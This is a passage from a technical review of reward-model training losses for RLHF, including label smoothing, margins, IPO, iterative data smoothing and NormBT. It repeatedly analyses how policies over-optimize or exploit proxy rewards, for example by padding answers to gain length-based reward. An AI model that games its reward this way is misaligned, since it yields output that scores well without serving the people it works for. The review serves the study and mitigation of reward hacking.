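Smoothing can worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated model. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response, and the labels in the dataset match that proportion. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives the correct probability, 0.70. With ε = 0.1, the average target is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the optimal score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The smoothed model is underconfident because the labels already reflected the annotators' disagreement. Smoothing improves calibration only if the model would otherwise have been too confident, for example because it had memorized individual labels.

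Smoothing also compresses wide gaps more than narrow ones. If the model can fit each pair separately, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces gaps of 0.85, 2 and 4 to 0.66, 1.4 and 2.0. No single change in the KL coefficient β would reproduce all three reductions.

The smoothed loss equals the average of the ordinary loss when each label is flipped at random with probability ε, so experiments with random flips give some indication of whether flatter targets protect against exploitation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and found that flipping 25% of the labels made exploitation under best-of-N more pronounced. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% label noise lowered the gold reward of every training method tested. Flatter targets did not protect these proxies,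 but the comparison with smoothing is imperfect because actual flips also train the model on wrong answers for particular pairs.

### Responses outside the training pairs

Label smoothing sets an optimal score gap only for pairs that the training data compares directly. If A outscores B by 2.2 points and B outscores C by 2.2, A outscores C by 4.4, and the loss doesn't discourage this larger gap unless the dataset also compares A with C.

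The limit matters even less for the new responses a policy finds during optimization. Suppose the longer answer won every training comparison, the winner was always 100 words longer, and the score rises in proportion to length. With ε = 0.1, 100 extra words add 2.2 points. A policy that learns to write 1,000 extra words gains 22 points, ten times the limit. With ε = 0.01, the same padding would add 46 points.

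Best-of-N picks the padded answer in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the stronger smoothing only divides every score by 2.1, and a smaller β would undo that change. Smoothing could reduce exploitability here only by changing which features the network learns to reward.

### Rare comparisons and iterative data smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) argue in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that hard labels do the most damage where data are scarce. They study a bandit, a decision problem with a fixed list of options, each with its own score. In their example, option 1 is worth 1, and options 2 and 3 are worth 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 wins each comparison with probability 0.73.

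The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between options 1 and 2. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 has only one outcome, so fitting it perfectly requires an infinite gap. With probability 0.27, option 3 wins and receives an infinitely higher score than option 1. A policy that fully optimizes the scores then chooses option 3 and earns a reward of 0 instead of 1.

Ordinary label smoothing wouldn't correct this mistake. With ε = 0.1, option 3 would still rank first, scoring 2.2 points above option 1 rather than infinitely far above it. The reward model has to account for how little evidence there is about option 3.

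Stopping early does this to some extent. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 would have about 462 more wins than losses, while option 3 would have either one more or one fewer. They suggest this is one reason a single pass through the data works well in practice.

Their own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training:

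1. Start with the annotators' labels, 1 or 0.
2. Train the reward model for one pass on the current labels.
3. Compute the model's implied probability for each pair.
4. Replace each label with (1 − s) · old label + s · implied probability, where s is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2.

In the neural network experiments, s was 0.7. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a pair whose label is 1, the new label is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72.

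When two options are compared often in the dataset, the gap between their scores moves quickly and matches the observed win rate while the labels are still close to the originals. When they are compared rarely, the gap hardly moves and the implied probability stays near 0.5. The label then drifts towards 0.5 too, so training no longer pushes the gap wider. In the three-option example, with well-chosen step sizes, the scores would be about 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which puts option 1 first.

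The method depends on stopping at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that if training continues until nothing changes, all the scores are equal and every label is 0.5. They also describe a variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence. Training with this variant can end at the true gaps, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and performed worse.

They first tested the method in simulated bandits with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. They computed the optimal policy at many penalty strengths and plotted true reward against KL divergence. With iterative smoothing, the policy reached the optimal reward at large KL, whereas ordinary training led to overoptimization. The policies are comparable at equal KL, but the result comes from a single random seed.

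For language models, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and drew labels at random with the probabilities its scores implied. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against them with PPO at β = 0.001. The ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. Even with the checkpoint that had the lowest evaluation loss, the policy began to overoptimize within a few thousand steps, whereas with iterative smoothing the gold reward kept rising.

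Because this comparison is by training step and softer labels tend to produce smaller scores, part of the benefit may come from slower optimization. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to random variation in the labels but acknowledge that bias may also contribute. If annotators consistently favour long answers, that preference appears in thousands of pairs, and iterative smoothing preserves it.

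### Wrong labels and preference strength

Wang and colleagues tried to find incorrect labels. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, and defined the preference strength of a pair as the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the training pairs the strength was negative, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

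GPT-4 labelled the validation pairs as a check on the measure. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength. If GPT-4's judgement is reliable, low strength is therefore a useful sign of a wrong label.

They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance, and flipping the labels in those tenths made the data useful. Models trained on the next two tenths performed at about chance level. On the tenth with the highest strength, training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose. Softened labels kept the training loss above zero and improved accuracy.

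The researchers also tried an adaptive margin, which makes the margin term equal to the pair's preference strength:

loss = −log σ(gap − strength).

The printed formula, apparently by mistake, puts the preference strength outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. The margin requires wider score gaps for strong preferences, but with hard labels it doesn't limit how wide those gaps can grow.

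Finally, they trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and no KL penalty, using five reward models.

| Reward model | Labels | KL divergence late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | Rises rapidly and fluctuates |
| Margin | Original | Rises rapidly and fluctuates |
| Flip | Suspect labels reversed | Rises steadily |
| Flip + margin | Suspect labels reversed | Rises steadily |
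| Soft label + margin | Labels softened where strength is negative | Rises steadily |

The margin alone did not stabilize training, but correcting or softening the suspect labels did. Flipped labels are still hard, and when Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the weakest tenth of the data, the implied probabilities approached 0 and 1 after about 5,000 steps, half as many as the baseline needed. Wide score gaps therefore do not by themselves make PPO unstable, and the accuracy of the labels seems to matter more.

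The experiment provides less evidence about exploitability. A steady rise in KL divergence doesn't show that the responses are good, and the researchers did not plot a gold reward against it. GPT-4 judged the final policies on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four modified reward models, including the margin model, whose training was unstable, led to clearly less harmful responses than the baseline, but helpfulness improved less. The PPO runs also didn't include a reward model with smoothing on every label, or one with soft labels and no margin.

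### Later tests of smoothing

More recent work has mostly measured accuracy, with mixed results. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons and tested each on three datasets. Label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points in four of the six tests, left it unchanged in one and raised it by 2.8 points in the other. A fixed margin did somewhat better, but its results were also inconsistent.

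*GRAM* reports that ordinary label smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% in one evaluation and from 82.1% to 82.5% in another. A smoothing method designed for generative reward models reached 70.6% and 83.6% in the same evaluations.

Smoothing may help most when the labels come from another model. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for music trained first on machine-generated labels and then on human ones. Smoothing in the first stage raised its final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matches the instructions. Without smoothing, the loss on real data rose substantially during the first stage while accuracy changed much less, a sign of growing overconfidence.

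Accuracy gains of this kind help any optimizer, but they don't show how a policy behaves at a given KL divergence. *RRPO* uses smoothing to protect a reward model from exploitation, but combines it with two other regularizers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, argue that smoothing and adaptive margins treat only the symptoms of reward hacking. They attribute the problem to reward models' reliance on dense internal features that mix quality with irrelevant cues such as length. The padding example supports this view, since smoothing there reduces the reward for length without removing it.

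### Near-certain preferences and the KL penalty

Extreme scores also weaken the KL penalty, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability p corresponds to a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Combining this with the formula for the optimal policy gives, for two responses,

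π*(winner)/π*(loser) = π₀(winner)/π₀(loser) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

At β = 1, a preference probability p of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and a p of 0.99 multiplies them by 99. If p = 1, the factor is infinite and the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however large β is. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 points to the score gap, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider it undesirable that small changes near certainty count as much as large changes around 0.5.

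Limited data make the problem worse. If the true preference for the better response is 0.8, three comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time, and the estimated preference will then be 1. With only one comparison per pair, every estimate is 0 or 1.

In practice, a separate reward model reduces the problem because it never fits the labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lacks this protection because it trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

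Their alternative, IPO, replaces the unbounded score with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β).

Suppose there are two responses, the first always beats the second, and both the starting policy and the comparison distribution give them equal probability. The first response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and beats the second the other half, so its reward is 0.75. The second response's reward is 0.25. The optimal policy chooses the first response with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability is 1 for every β.

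IPO can also train directly on preference pairs. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the starting policy. The loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))².

Unlike the ordinary loss, the IPO loss rises again if h exceeds its target. In DPO, β · h is the score gap, so IPO's target corresponds to a gap of 0.5. Label smoothing has the same target when ε is about 0.38.

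In simulations with three options, DPO converged on a single option at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the IPO loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Both probabilities can fall while the policy moves to a third response outside the dataset, which could be an exploit. The choice of comparison distribution also matters. If the comparison responses are very poor, almost any reasonable answer beats them, and IPO's reward barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses the effects of this choice over repeated rounds of training.

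### Sensitivity to strong preferences

Near-certain probabilities also leave the scores poorly determined. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how a small change in one preference affects the model's prediction for another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and B is the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B.

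In the paper's example, C beats B with probability 0.02. One model gives A a probability of 0.9999 of beating C, and another gives it 0.9801. These probabilities differ by only 2 percentage points, but the score gaps between A and C are 9.2 and 3.9, so the first model implies that A beats B with probability 0.995 and the second implies 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its formula gives 0.995.) The loss for a hard label on the A–C pair is 0.0001 under the first model and 0.02 under the second, a difference that does little to favor either model in training.

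Strong preferences are common in real reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public models on 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model implied a preference probability below 0.1 or of at least 0.9 for 57% of the pairs, and a smaller model from OpenAssistant did so for 18%. Nemotron also seems overconfident. Where it was more than 95% sure, it disagreed with at least 26% of the labels, compared with less than 5% for a calibrated model. Part of this disagreement must come from the labels, since Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues.

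Xu and Kankanhalli constructed a case in which this sensitivity reversed Nemotron's ranking. A user asks for a poison that makes someone ill. One response asks, "Why do you want to know this?", and a second asks the same question but adds that the assistant isn't sure it wants to tell. The implied probability of being preferred to a long harmful answer is 0.9993 for the first response and 0.982 for the second, so the added sentence lowers the score by 3.3 points. Against a shorter harmful answer, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.44, so the second response ranks below the harmful one. They wrote these variants to produce the effect, so the example shows that such reversals exist, but not how often they occur.

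They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. When one preference was fixed at 99%, modest changes in a second took the model from almost never to almost always choosing one animal over another in a pair absent from the data. When the first preference was 50%, the model's choice changed more gradually. Some large shifts fell outside the regions the theory predicts, which the researchers think may reflect the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimization.

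Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken strong preferences. Label smoothing can weaken them. With ε = 0.05, the optimal gap on a training pair is 2.9, well below the 9.2 in the example. However, some preferences should be near-certain, such as the preference for refusing to help poison someone. At β = 1, a gap of 2.9 multiplies the odds of refusal by only 19, compared with 999 for a preference of 0.999. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would also make the implied probabilities less sensitive, but it would not correct Nemotron's mistaken ranking.

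## Margin terms in the loss

A margin term widens score gaps, unlike label smoothing, which narrows them. Developers usually add one to use information about how strongly annotators preferred the winning response. For example, Meta's annotators marked each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Most developers discard such ratings and train only on which response won, and Lambert notes that there is no standard way of using them.

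Meta did use the ratings in the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. The loss in *Llama 2* (2023) is

loss = −log σ(gap − m),

where m is large for pairs with clearly different responses and small for similar ones. In Lambert's example, annotators grade responses from 1 to 5, and a pair with grades of 5 and 2 gets m = 3.

### How a margin widens score gaps

With a margin of m = 3, a score gap of 5 gives the same loss as a gap of 2 without the margin. The magnitude of the slope is σ(m − gap), so training keeps pushing the scores apart at gaps where the ordinary loss is almost flat.

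| Current gap | Slope, no margin | Slope, m = 1 | Slope, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

If training could move a single gap freely, starting from zero, 100 units of training would take it to 4.6 without a margin, 5.6 with m = 1 and 7.5 with m = 3. The margin adds roughly m points to the gap but doesn't limit how large it can grow.

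Conflicting labels do limit the gap, but the margin raises the limit. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response, and m = 1 applies to whichever response won. For a gap g in favour of the first response, the average loss is

−0.7 · log σ(g − 1) − 0.3 · log σ(−g − 1).

Consider a pair of responses where 70% of annotators prefer the first, and a loss with a margin of 1. The expected loss is lowest when the reward gap g satisfies 0.7 · σ(1 − g) = 0.3 · σ(1 + g), which holds at g = 1.43. That gap corresponds to a prediction that 81% of annotators prefer the first response. Without the margin, the best gap is 0.85, which corresponds to the correct 70%.

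| Share preferring the first response | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 (implies 60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.43 (81%) | 3.29 (96%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

A margin therefore makes a well-calibrated model overconfident. With m = 1, the three gaps grow by factors of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.4, so no single change to the KL coefficient β would cancel the effect.

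Margins that follow the ratings stretch the scores differently. If the 60% pair gets no margin and the 90% pair gets m = 3, the score gap for the 90% pair is about twelve times the gap for the 60% pair, instead of five times. At β = 1, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the strongly preferred response by about 160, compared with 9 under a calibrated model.

### What Meta gained, and why it dropped the term

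Meta found that the margin improved the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with clearly different responses, which were already the easiest to judge. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. The team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but the paper doesn't compare chat models trained with and without the margin.

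The margin also split the scores into two clusters, and a larger margin made the split more pronounced. The example scores in *Llama 2* lie between 0 and 1 because the reward model's output has passed through a sigmoid. The sigmoid maps raw scores far from zero to values near 0 or 1, so the split may only reflect wider gaps between raw scores.

Meta describes its reward models as well calibrated, meaning that their average score rose with the quality grades that three annotators gave each response on a seven-point scale. This differs from the sense used here, because a reward model can meet that standard and still imply a preference probability of 81% where the true figure is 70%.

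Wider scores would have had little direct effect on Meta's chat models. In the earlier rounds of training, Meta sampled several responses, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned on it, so only the order of the scores mattered. When Meta added PPO, it converted the scores back to the raw scale and standardized them before subtracting the KL penalty. Standardizing cancels a uniform increase in scale, but not a change in the relative spacing of the scores.

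For Llama 3, Meta kept the same training objective but removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the removal to diminishing improvements as the amount of data grew. This is plausible, since with enough comparisons a reward model can learn from wins and losses alone which differences are large. Meta had already collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Its stated reason doesn't concern exploitation, so the removal isn't evidence that margins made the reward models easier or harder to exploit.

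### Preference strength as a weight

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) moved the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

loss = −m · log σ(gap).

This loss, called scaled Bradley–Terry, has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the dataset. If every label for a pair carries the same weight, the best gap does not change. The 70% pair still ends at 0.85, and the model stays calibrated on it. The gap does widen faster for a pair whose winner never varies, but after 100 units of training it reaches 5.7 with a weight of 3, compared with 7.5 with a margin of 3 inside the sigmoid.

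The two losses can also disagree about which response is better. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer the first response (m = 1) and 30% strongly prefer the second (m = 3). The weighted votes are 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so scaled Bradley–Terry puts the second response ahead by 0.25 points. With the same values of m inside the sigmoid, the first response leads by 1.31 points. Weighting the loss by m gives a minority with strong preferences more influence. A developer may want this, but the score gap then no longer corresponds to the share of annotators who prefer each response.

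Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that *HelpSteer2-Preference* found the weighted loss outperformed Meta's version. Their own experiments and those of another group gave less consistent results.

### Estimating a margin for each pair

Many preference datasets have no strength ratings, and annotators who agree about which response is better may still rate the difference inconsistently. Several groups have therefore estimated the margin in other ways.

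#### The average gap in the batch

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 rate preference strength in the HH dataset. Using these ratings as margins raised accuracy on the HH test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. They then replaced the ratings with the average score gap in the current training batch, which requires no extra annotation. This margin applies only to pairs whose gap is below that average, and the other pairs keep the ordinary loss.

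In a batch with an average gap of 2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a slope of 0.82 instead of 0.38, while a pair with a gap of 3.5 keeps its slope of 0.03. As the gaps of the below-average pairs widen, the average and the margin both rise, and nothing in the loss stops this growth.

The method also steepens the loss on pairs that the model orders contrary to the label. For a gap of −1 in the same batch, the slope rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Some of these pairs will have wrong labels. Qin and colleagues expect margins to reduce the effect of noisy data, but this margin seems more likely to increase it. The adaptive margin of Wang and colleagues instead becomes negative for pairs with suspect labels.

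Accuracy still rose in all 30 combinations of five base models and six datasets. The smallest model gained the most, going from 58.9% to 65.2% on HH, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points. The benefit shrank with a larger model here, as it did with more data in Meta's results.

Qin and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N, for N from 2 to 256, and avoided PPO because it is unstable. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected responses on 500 prompts. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at N = 64 for a 410-million-parameter reward model and at N = 8 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, then levelled off or fell slightly. These peaks correspond to KL divergences of 3.2 and 1.2 nats. The decline could be mild overoptimization, but oddly the larger reward model peaked first, and with 500 prompts each win rate is uncertain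 by about two points. All the win rates stayed above 50%.

#### The reward model's own likelihoods

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their act-adaptive margin comes from the reward model's ability to generate text:

m = (language-modelling loss on the rejected response) − (language-modelling loss on the chosen one).

The margin is positive when the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one, which Fang and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence in the label. When the margin is negative, the loss pushes less hard than the ordinary loss. The margin formula sums the loss over all the tokens of each response, so a long rejected response raises the margin and a long chosen response lowers it. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's ability to generate text, since the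 margin would otherwise lose its meaning.

The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 4,600 expert-labelled pairs for how attractive a character is and 4,873 for consistency with the character's background. The table below shows their agreement with human labels, averaged over characters seen and not seen in training.

| Training method | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
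| Act-adaptive margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and text-generation term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus extra machine-labelled data | 69.4% | 68.2% |

These gains are large, but the baseline was close to guessing. On a general preference dataset of 80,000 pairs, the margin and the text-generation term raised accuracy from 87.4% to 90.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in chat, safety and reasoning. Using margins assigned by GPT-4o gave 88.2%. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the margin and the text-generation term raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.1%, while GPT-4o's margins lowered it slightly to 66.2%.

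Fang and colleagues also trained chat models with DPO, using the reward models to score the responses. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average rating on a role-playing benchmark rose from 3.26 with the ordinary reward model to 3.58 with the one trained with a margin. The result shows that the preference data improved, but it provides little evidence about overoptimization because they measured quality only at the end of training.

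#### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues replace ratings with a simpler question. An annotator looks at two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If the first is stronger, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

loss = −log σ(gap(A, B) − gap(C, D)).

Training treats the second gap as a fixed number. Otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the scores of C and D.

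In these experiments, the reward is implicit in a DPO policy. The reward gap between two responses is β times the change in their log-odds since the start of training. With β = 0.1, widening the gap by one point requires the log-odds to change by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A margin therefore changes the policy directly, whereas in ordinary RLHF it only changes the scores that a policy is later trained on.

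In their first version, the margins had no upper bound, and the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. Once a strong preference has widened a gap, that gap can become the margin for a still stronger preference, so large margins may lead to even larger ones. The researchers limited the margin to between 0 and 10 and computed it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

The experiments compared six versions of DPO by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The two versions with inferred margins differ in how they select preferences to compare. "Balanced" gives every preference the same number of weaker partners, while "random" pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences appear as the stronger partner more often. UltraRM, a larger reward model, supplied the gold reward and scored each policy against plain DPO.

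| Loss | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Inferred margin, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Inferred margin, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

Accuracy predicted response quality poorly. The balanced version was almost nine points more accurate than plain DPO, but it got more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, and its responses were worse than the random version's. The margin and the weight had nearly equal accuracy, but their win rates differed by almost eight points.

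This comparison doesn't show that margins protect against exploitation. The researchers tracked KL divergence but compared the policies at the end of training rather than at equal KL. A margin pushes a DPO policy further from its starting point, so part of the policy's advantage may come from more optimization. UltraRM was also trained on the same UltraFeedback data, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts.

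A second pass through the data gives some indication of the effect of further optimization. It lowered the win rate from 61.3% to 56.1% when ratings were used as margins, but raised it from 53.7% to 59.5% when they were used as weights. Accuracy on test pairs fell in both cases, so ordinary overfitting may explain the lower win rate with margins.

A similar pattern appeared with only 7,500 preferences. The random version's win rate was 57% with one comparison per preference, 77% with four and 72% with 16. Using ratings as margins gave 60% on the same preferences. Chittepu and colleagues recommend inferred margins for small datasets, but the best versions trained on four or eight times as many examples as the ratings baseline, so the advantage is hard to attribute to the margins alone.

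### Update size and NormBT

A margin changes the size of the update from a pair by changing the prediction-error term. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that the update's size also depends on a second factor, unrelated to how wrong the model is.

The last layer of a reward model usually multiplies the network's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers h, by a list of weights w. The score gap is w · (h₁ − h₂), where h₁ belongs to the preferred response and h₂ to the rejected one. For the ordinary loss, the update to w has size

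σ(−gap) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the representations vary smoothly. In their measurements, updates grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction error.

For example, suppose a model gets two pairs equally wrong, with a gap of −1 in each. One pair is a refusal and a harmful answer, whose representations are 20 units apart. The other is a correct program and a copy with one bug, whose representations are 2 units apart. The prediction error is 0.73 for both pairs, but the update to w is 14.6 for the first pair and only 1.46 for the second, which is harder to separate because its representations are closer.

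The score gap between two programs cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between their representations. To meet a large margin on two similar programs, the network must either move their representations apart or lengthen w, and a longer w also widens the gaps on other pairs.

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss for each pair by

(running average of the distances) / (distance for this pair).

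With an average distance of 10, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 5, and both updates become 7.3. Removing the running average lowered NormBT's average score on RewardBench from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the ordinary loss's score. The method requires neither strength ratings nor wider gaps.

#### A head-to-head comparison

Xie and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of several preference datasets, and tuned the learning rate for each of the older losses. The margins and weights are rating differences supplied with the data, and label smoothing uses ε = 0.1. These are the models' accuracies on RewardBench.

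| Loss | Gemma 2B, reasoning | Gemma 2B, average | Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning | Llama 3.2 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | 73.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| Margin as a weight | 78.1% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| NormBT | 80.7% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

The margin inside the sigmoid lowered the average for both models by about a point. The weighted loss performed roughly the same as the ordinary loss, and label smoothing did worse on average. Xie and colleagues suspect that the margins led the models to overfit noisy ratings. Unified-Feedback also combines several sources, whose ratings may not be comparable. The margin did help in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, which has one set of rating rules.

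Most of these differences are small. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison between NormBT and the ordinary loss with five random seeds and half the data, the average improvement was 1.5 ± 0.6 points, and the improvement in reasoning was 5.2 ± 2.1 points. A one-point drop from a margin in a single run could be chance, but it is no reason to expect a gain.

They then tested the Gemma reward models with best-of-N on 1,000 prompts, using up to 402 samples (a KL divergence of 5 nats). A 7-billion-parameter gold model judged the selected responses. NormBT selected responses with higher gold reward than any of the other losses did, and adding its weights to each of the other losses also improved their selections. Label smoothing improved the most, and the same addition raised its RewardBench average from 70.0% to 73.5%.

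Because best-of-N ignores score scale and the comparison is at equal KL, NormBT's advantage must come from better ranking. However, the gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, including the pairs used to train the smaller models, so it may share some of their mistakes. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that doing so would be a more informative test. They also warn that NormBT could amplify noise, because near-duplicate responses with arbitrary labels are also close together and so receive large weights.

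### A threshold that stops the gap from growing

Meta's loss never stops widening the gap on a pair with consistent labels. A hinge loss, a standard tool in classification, does:

loss = max(0, m − gap).

The hinge loss has a slope of magnitude 1 while the gap is below the margin m, and zero afterwards. Training therefore pushes each pair's gap up to m, after which the pair stops affecting training. Researchers have tried hinge losses on separate reward models, and *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one directly to a policy.

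RePO scores a response by the average log-probability that the policy gives to its tokens, and uses no reward model. The gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. With m = 0.4, a pair drops out of training once the typical token of the preferred response is about 1.5 times as likely as that of the rejected one. In one run with this setting, 48% of the pairs had passed the threshold by step 200 and 58% by step 400.

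Wu and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0 to 1 on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The average gap over the training pairs rose steadily with the threshold. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. They fitted this hump with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning,

quality = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants. Gao and colleagues defined d through the KL divergence, whereas Wu and colleagues used the average score gap during training, which they could compute without a reference model. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 over the course of training worked better than keeping it fixed. At its best settings, RePO's win rates, adjusted for response length, were 57.7% for Llama and 73.6% for Gemma, compared with 55.6% and 72.4% for SimPO, a similar method with a smooth loss and a margin.

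The hump in RePO's win rate resembles overoptimization, and it is the most direct evidence from the margin experiments that gaps can be too wide. But a wider gap in RePO changes the policy, not a model that scores it. The threshold works more like a limit on how far to optimize, similar to stopping early or raising β. The fall in win rate at high thresholds therefore doesn't show that a separate reward model with wide score gaps would be easier to exploit.

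*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a term to DPO that enlarges the gaps. The term pushes hardest on pairs whose gap is near the median for all training pairs, and that median rises as the gaps grow. The method also removes pairs that seem mislabelled and arranges the data so that each batch contains a wide range of gaps. With all three changes, models of 1 to 3 billion parameters improved on existing methods by an average of 3.4% in length-adjusted win rate. According to the paper, each change contributed, but these win rates don't show what would happen if the gaps kept growing.

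Their argument for wider gaps rests on Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows training. If a policy gives only two responses, each half the time, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so a wider gap means a higher variance. But Razin and colleagues measured variance over the policy's own responses, which can differ greatly from the pairs in a dataset.

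## Penalties on score size during reward-model training

Hard labels and margin terms both allow score gaps to keep growing on pairs with consistent labels. A developer can counteract this by adding to the training loss a penalty that rises as scores move away from zero. A coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength.

Some penalties fix only the offset, an arbitrary constant that the ordinary loss does not determine. Others shrink the spread of the scores or limit the most extreme ones.

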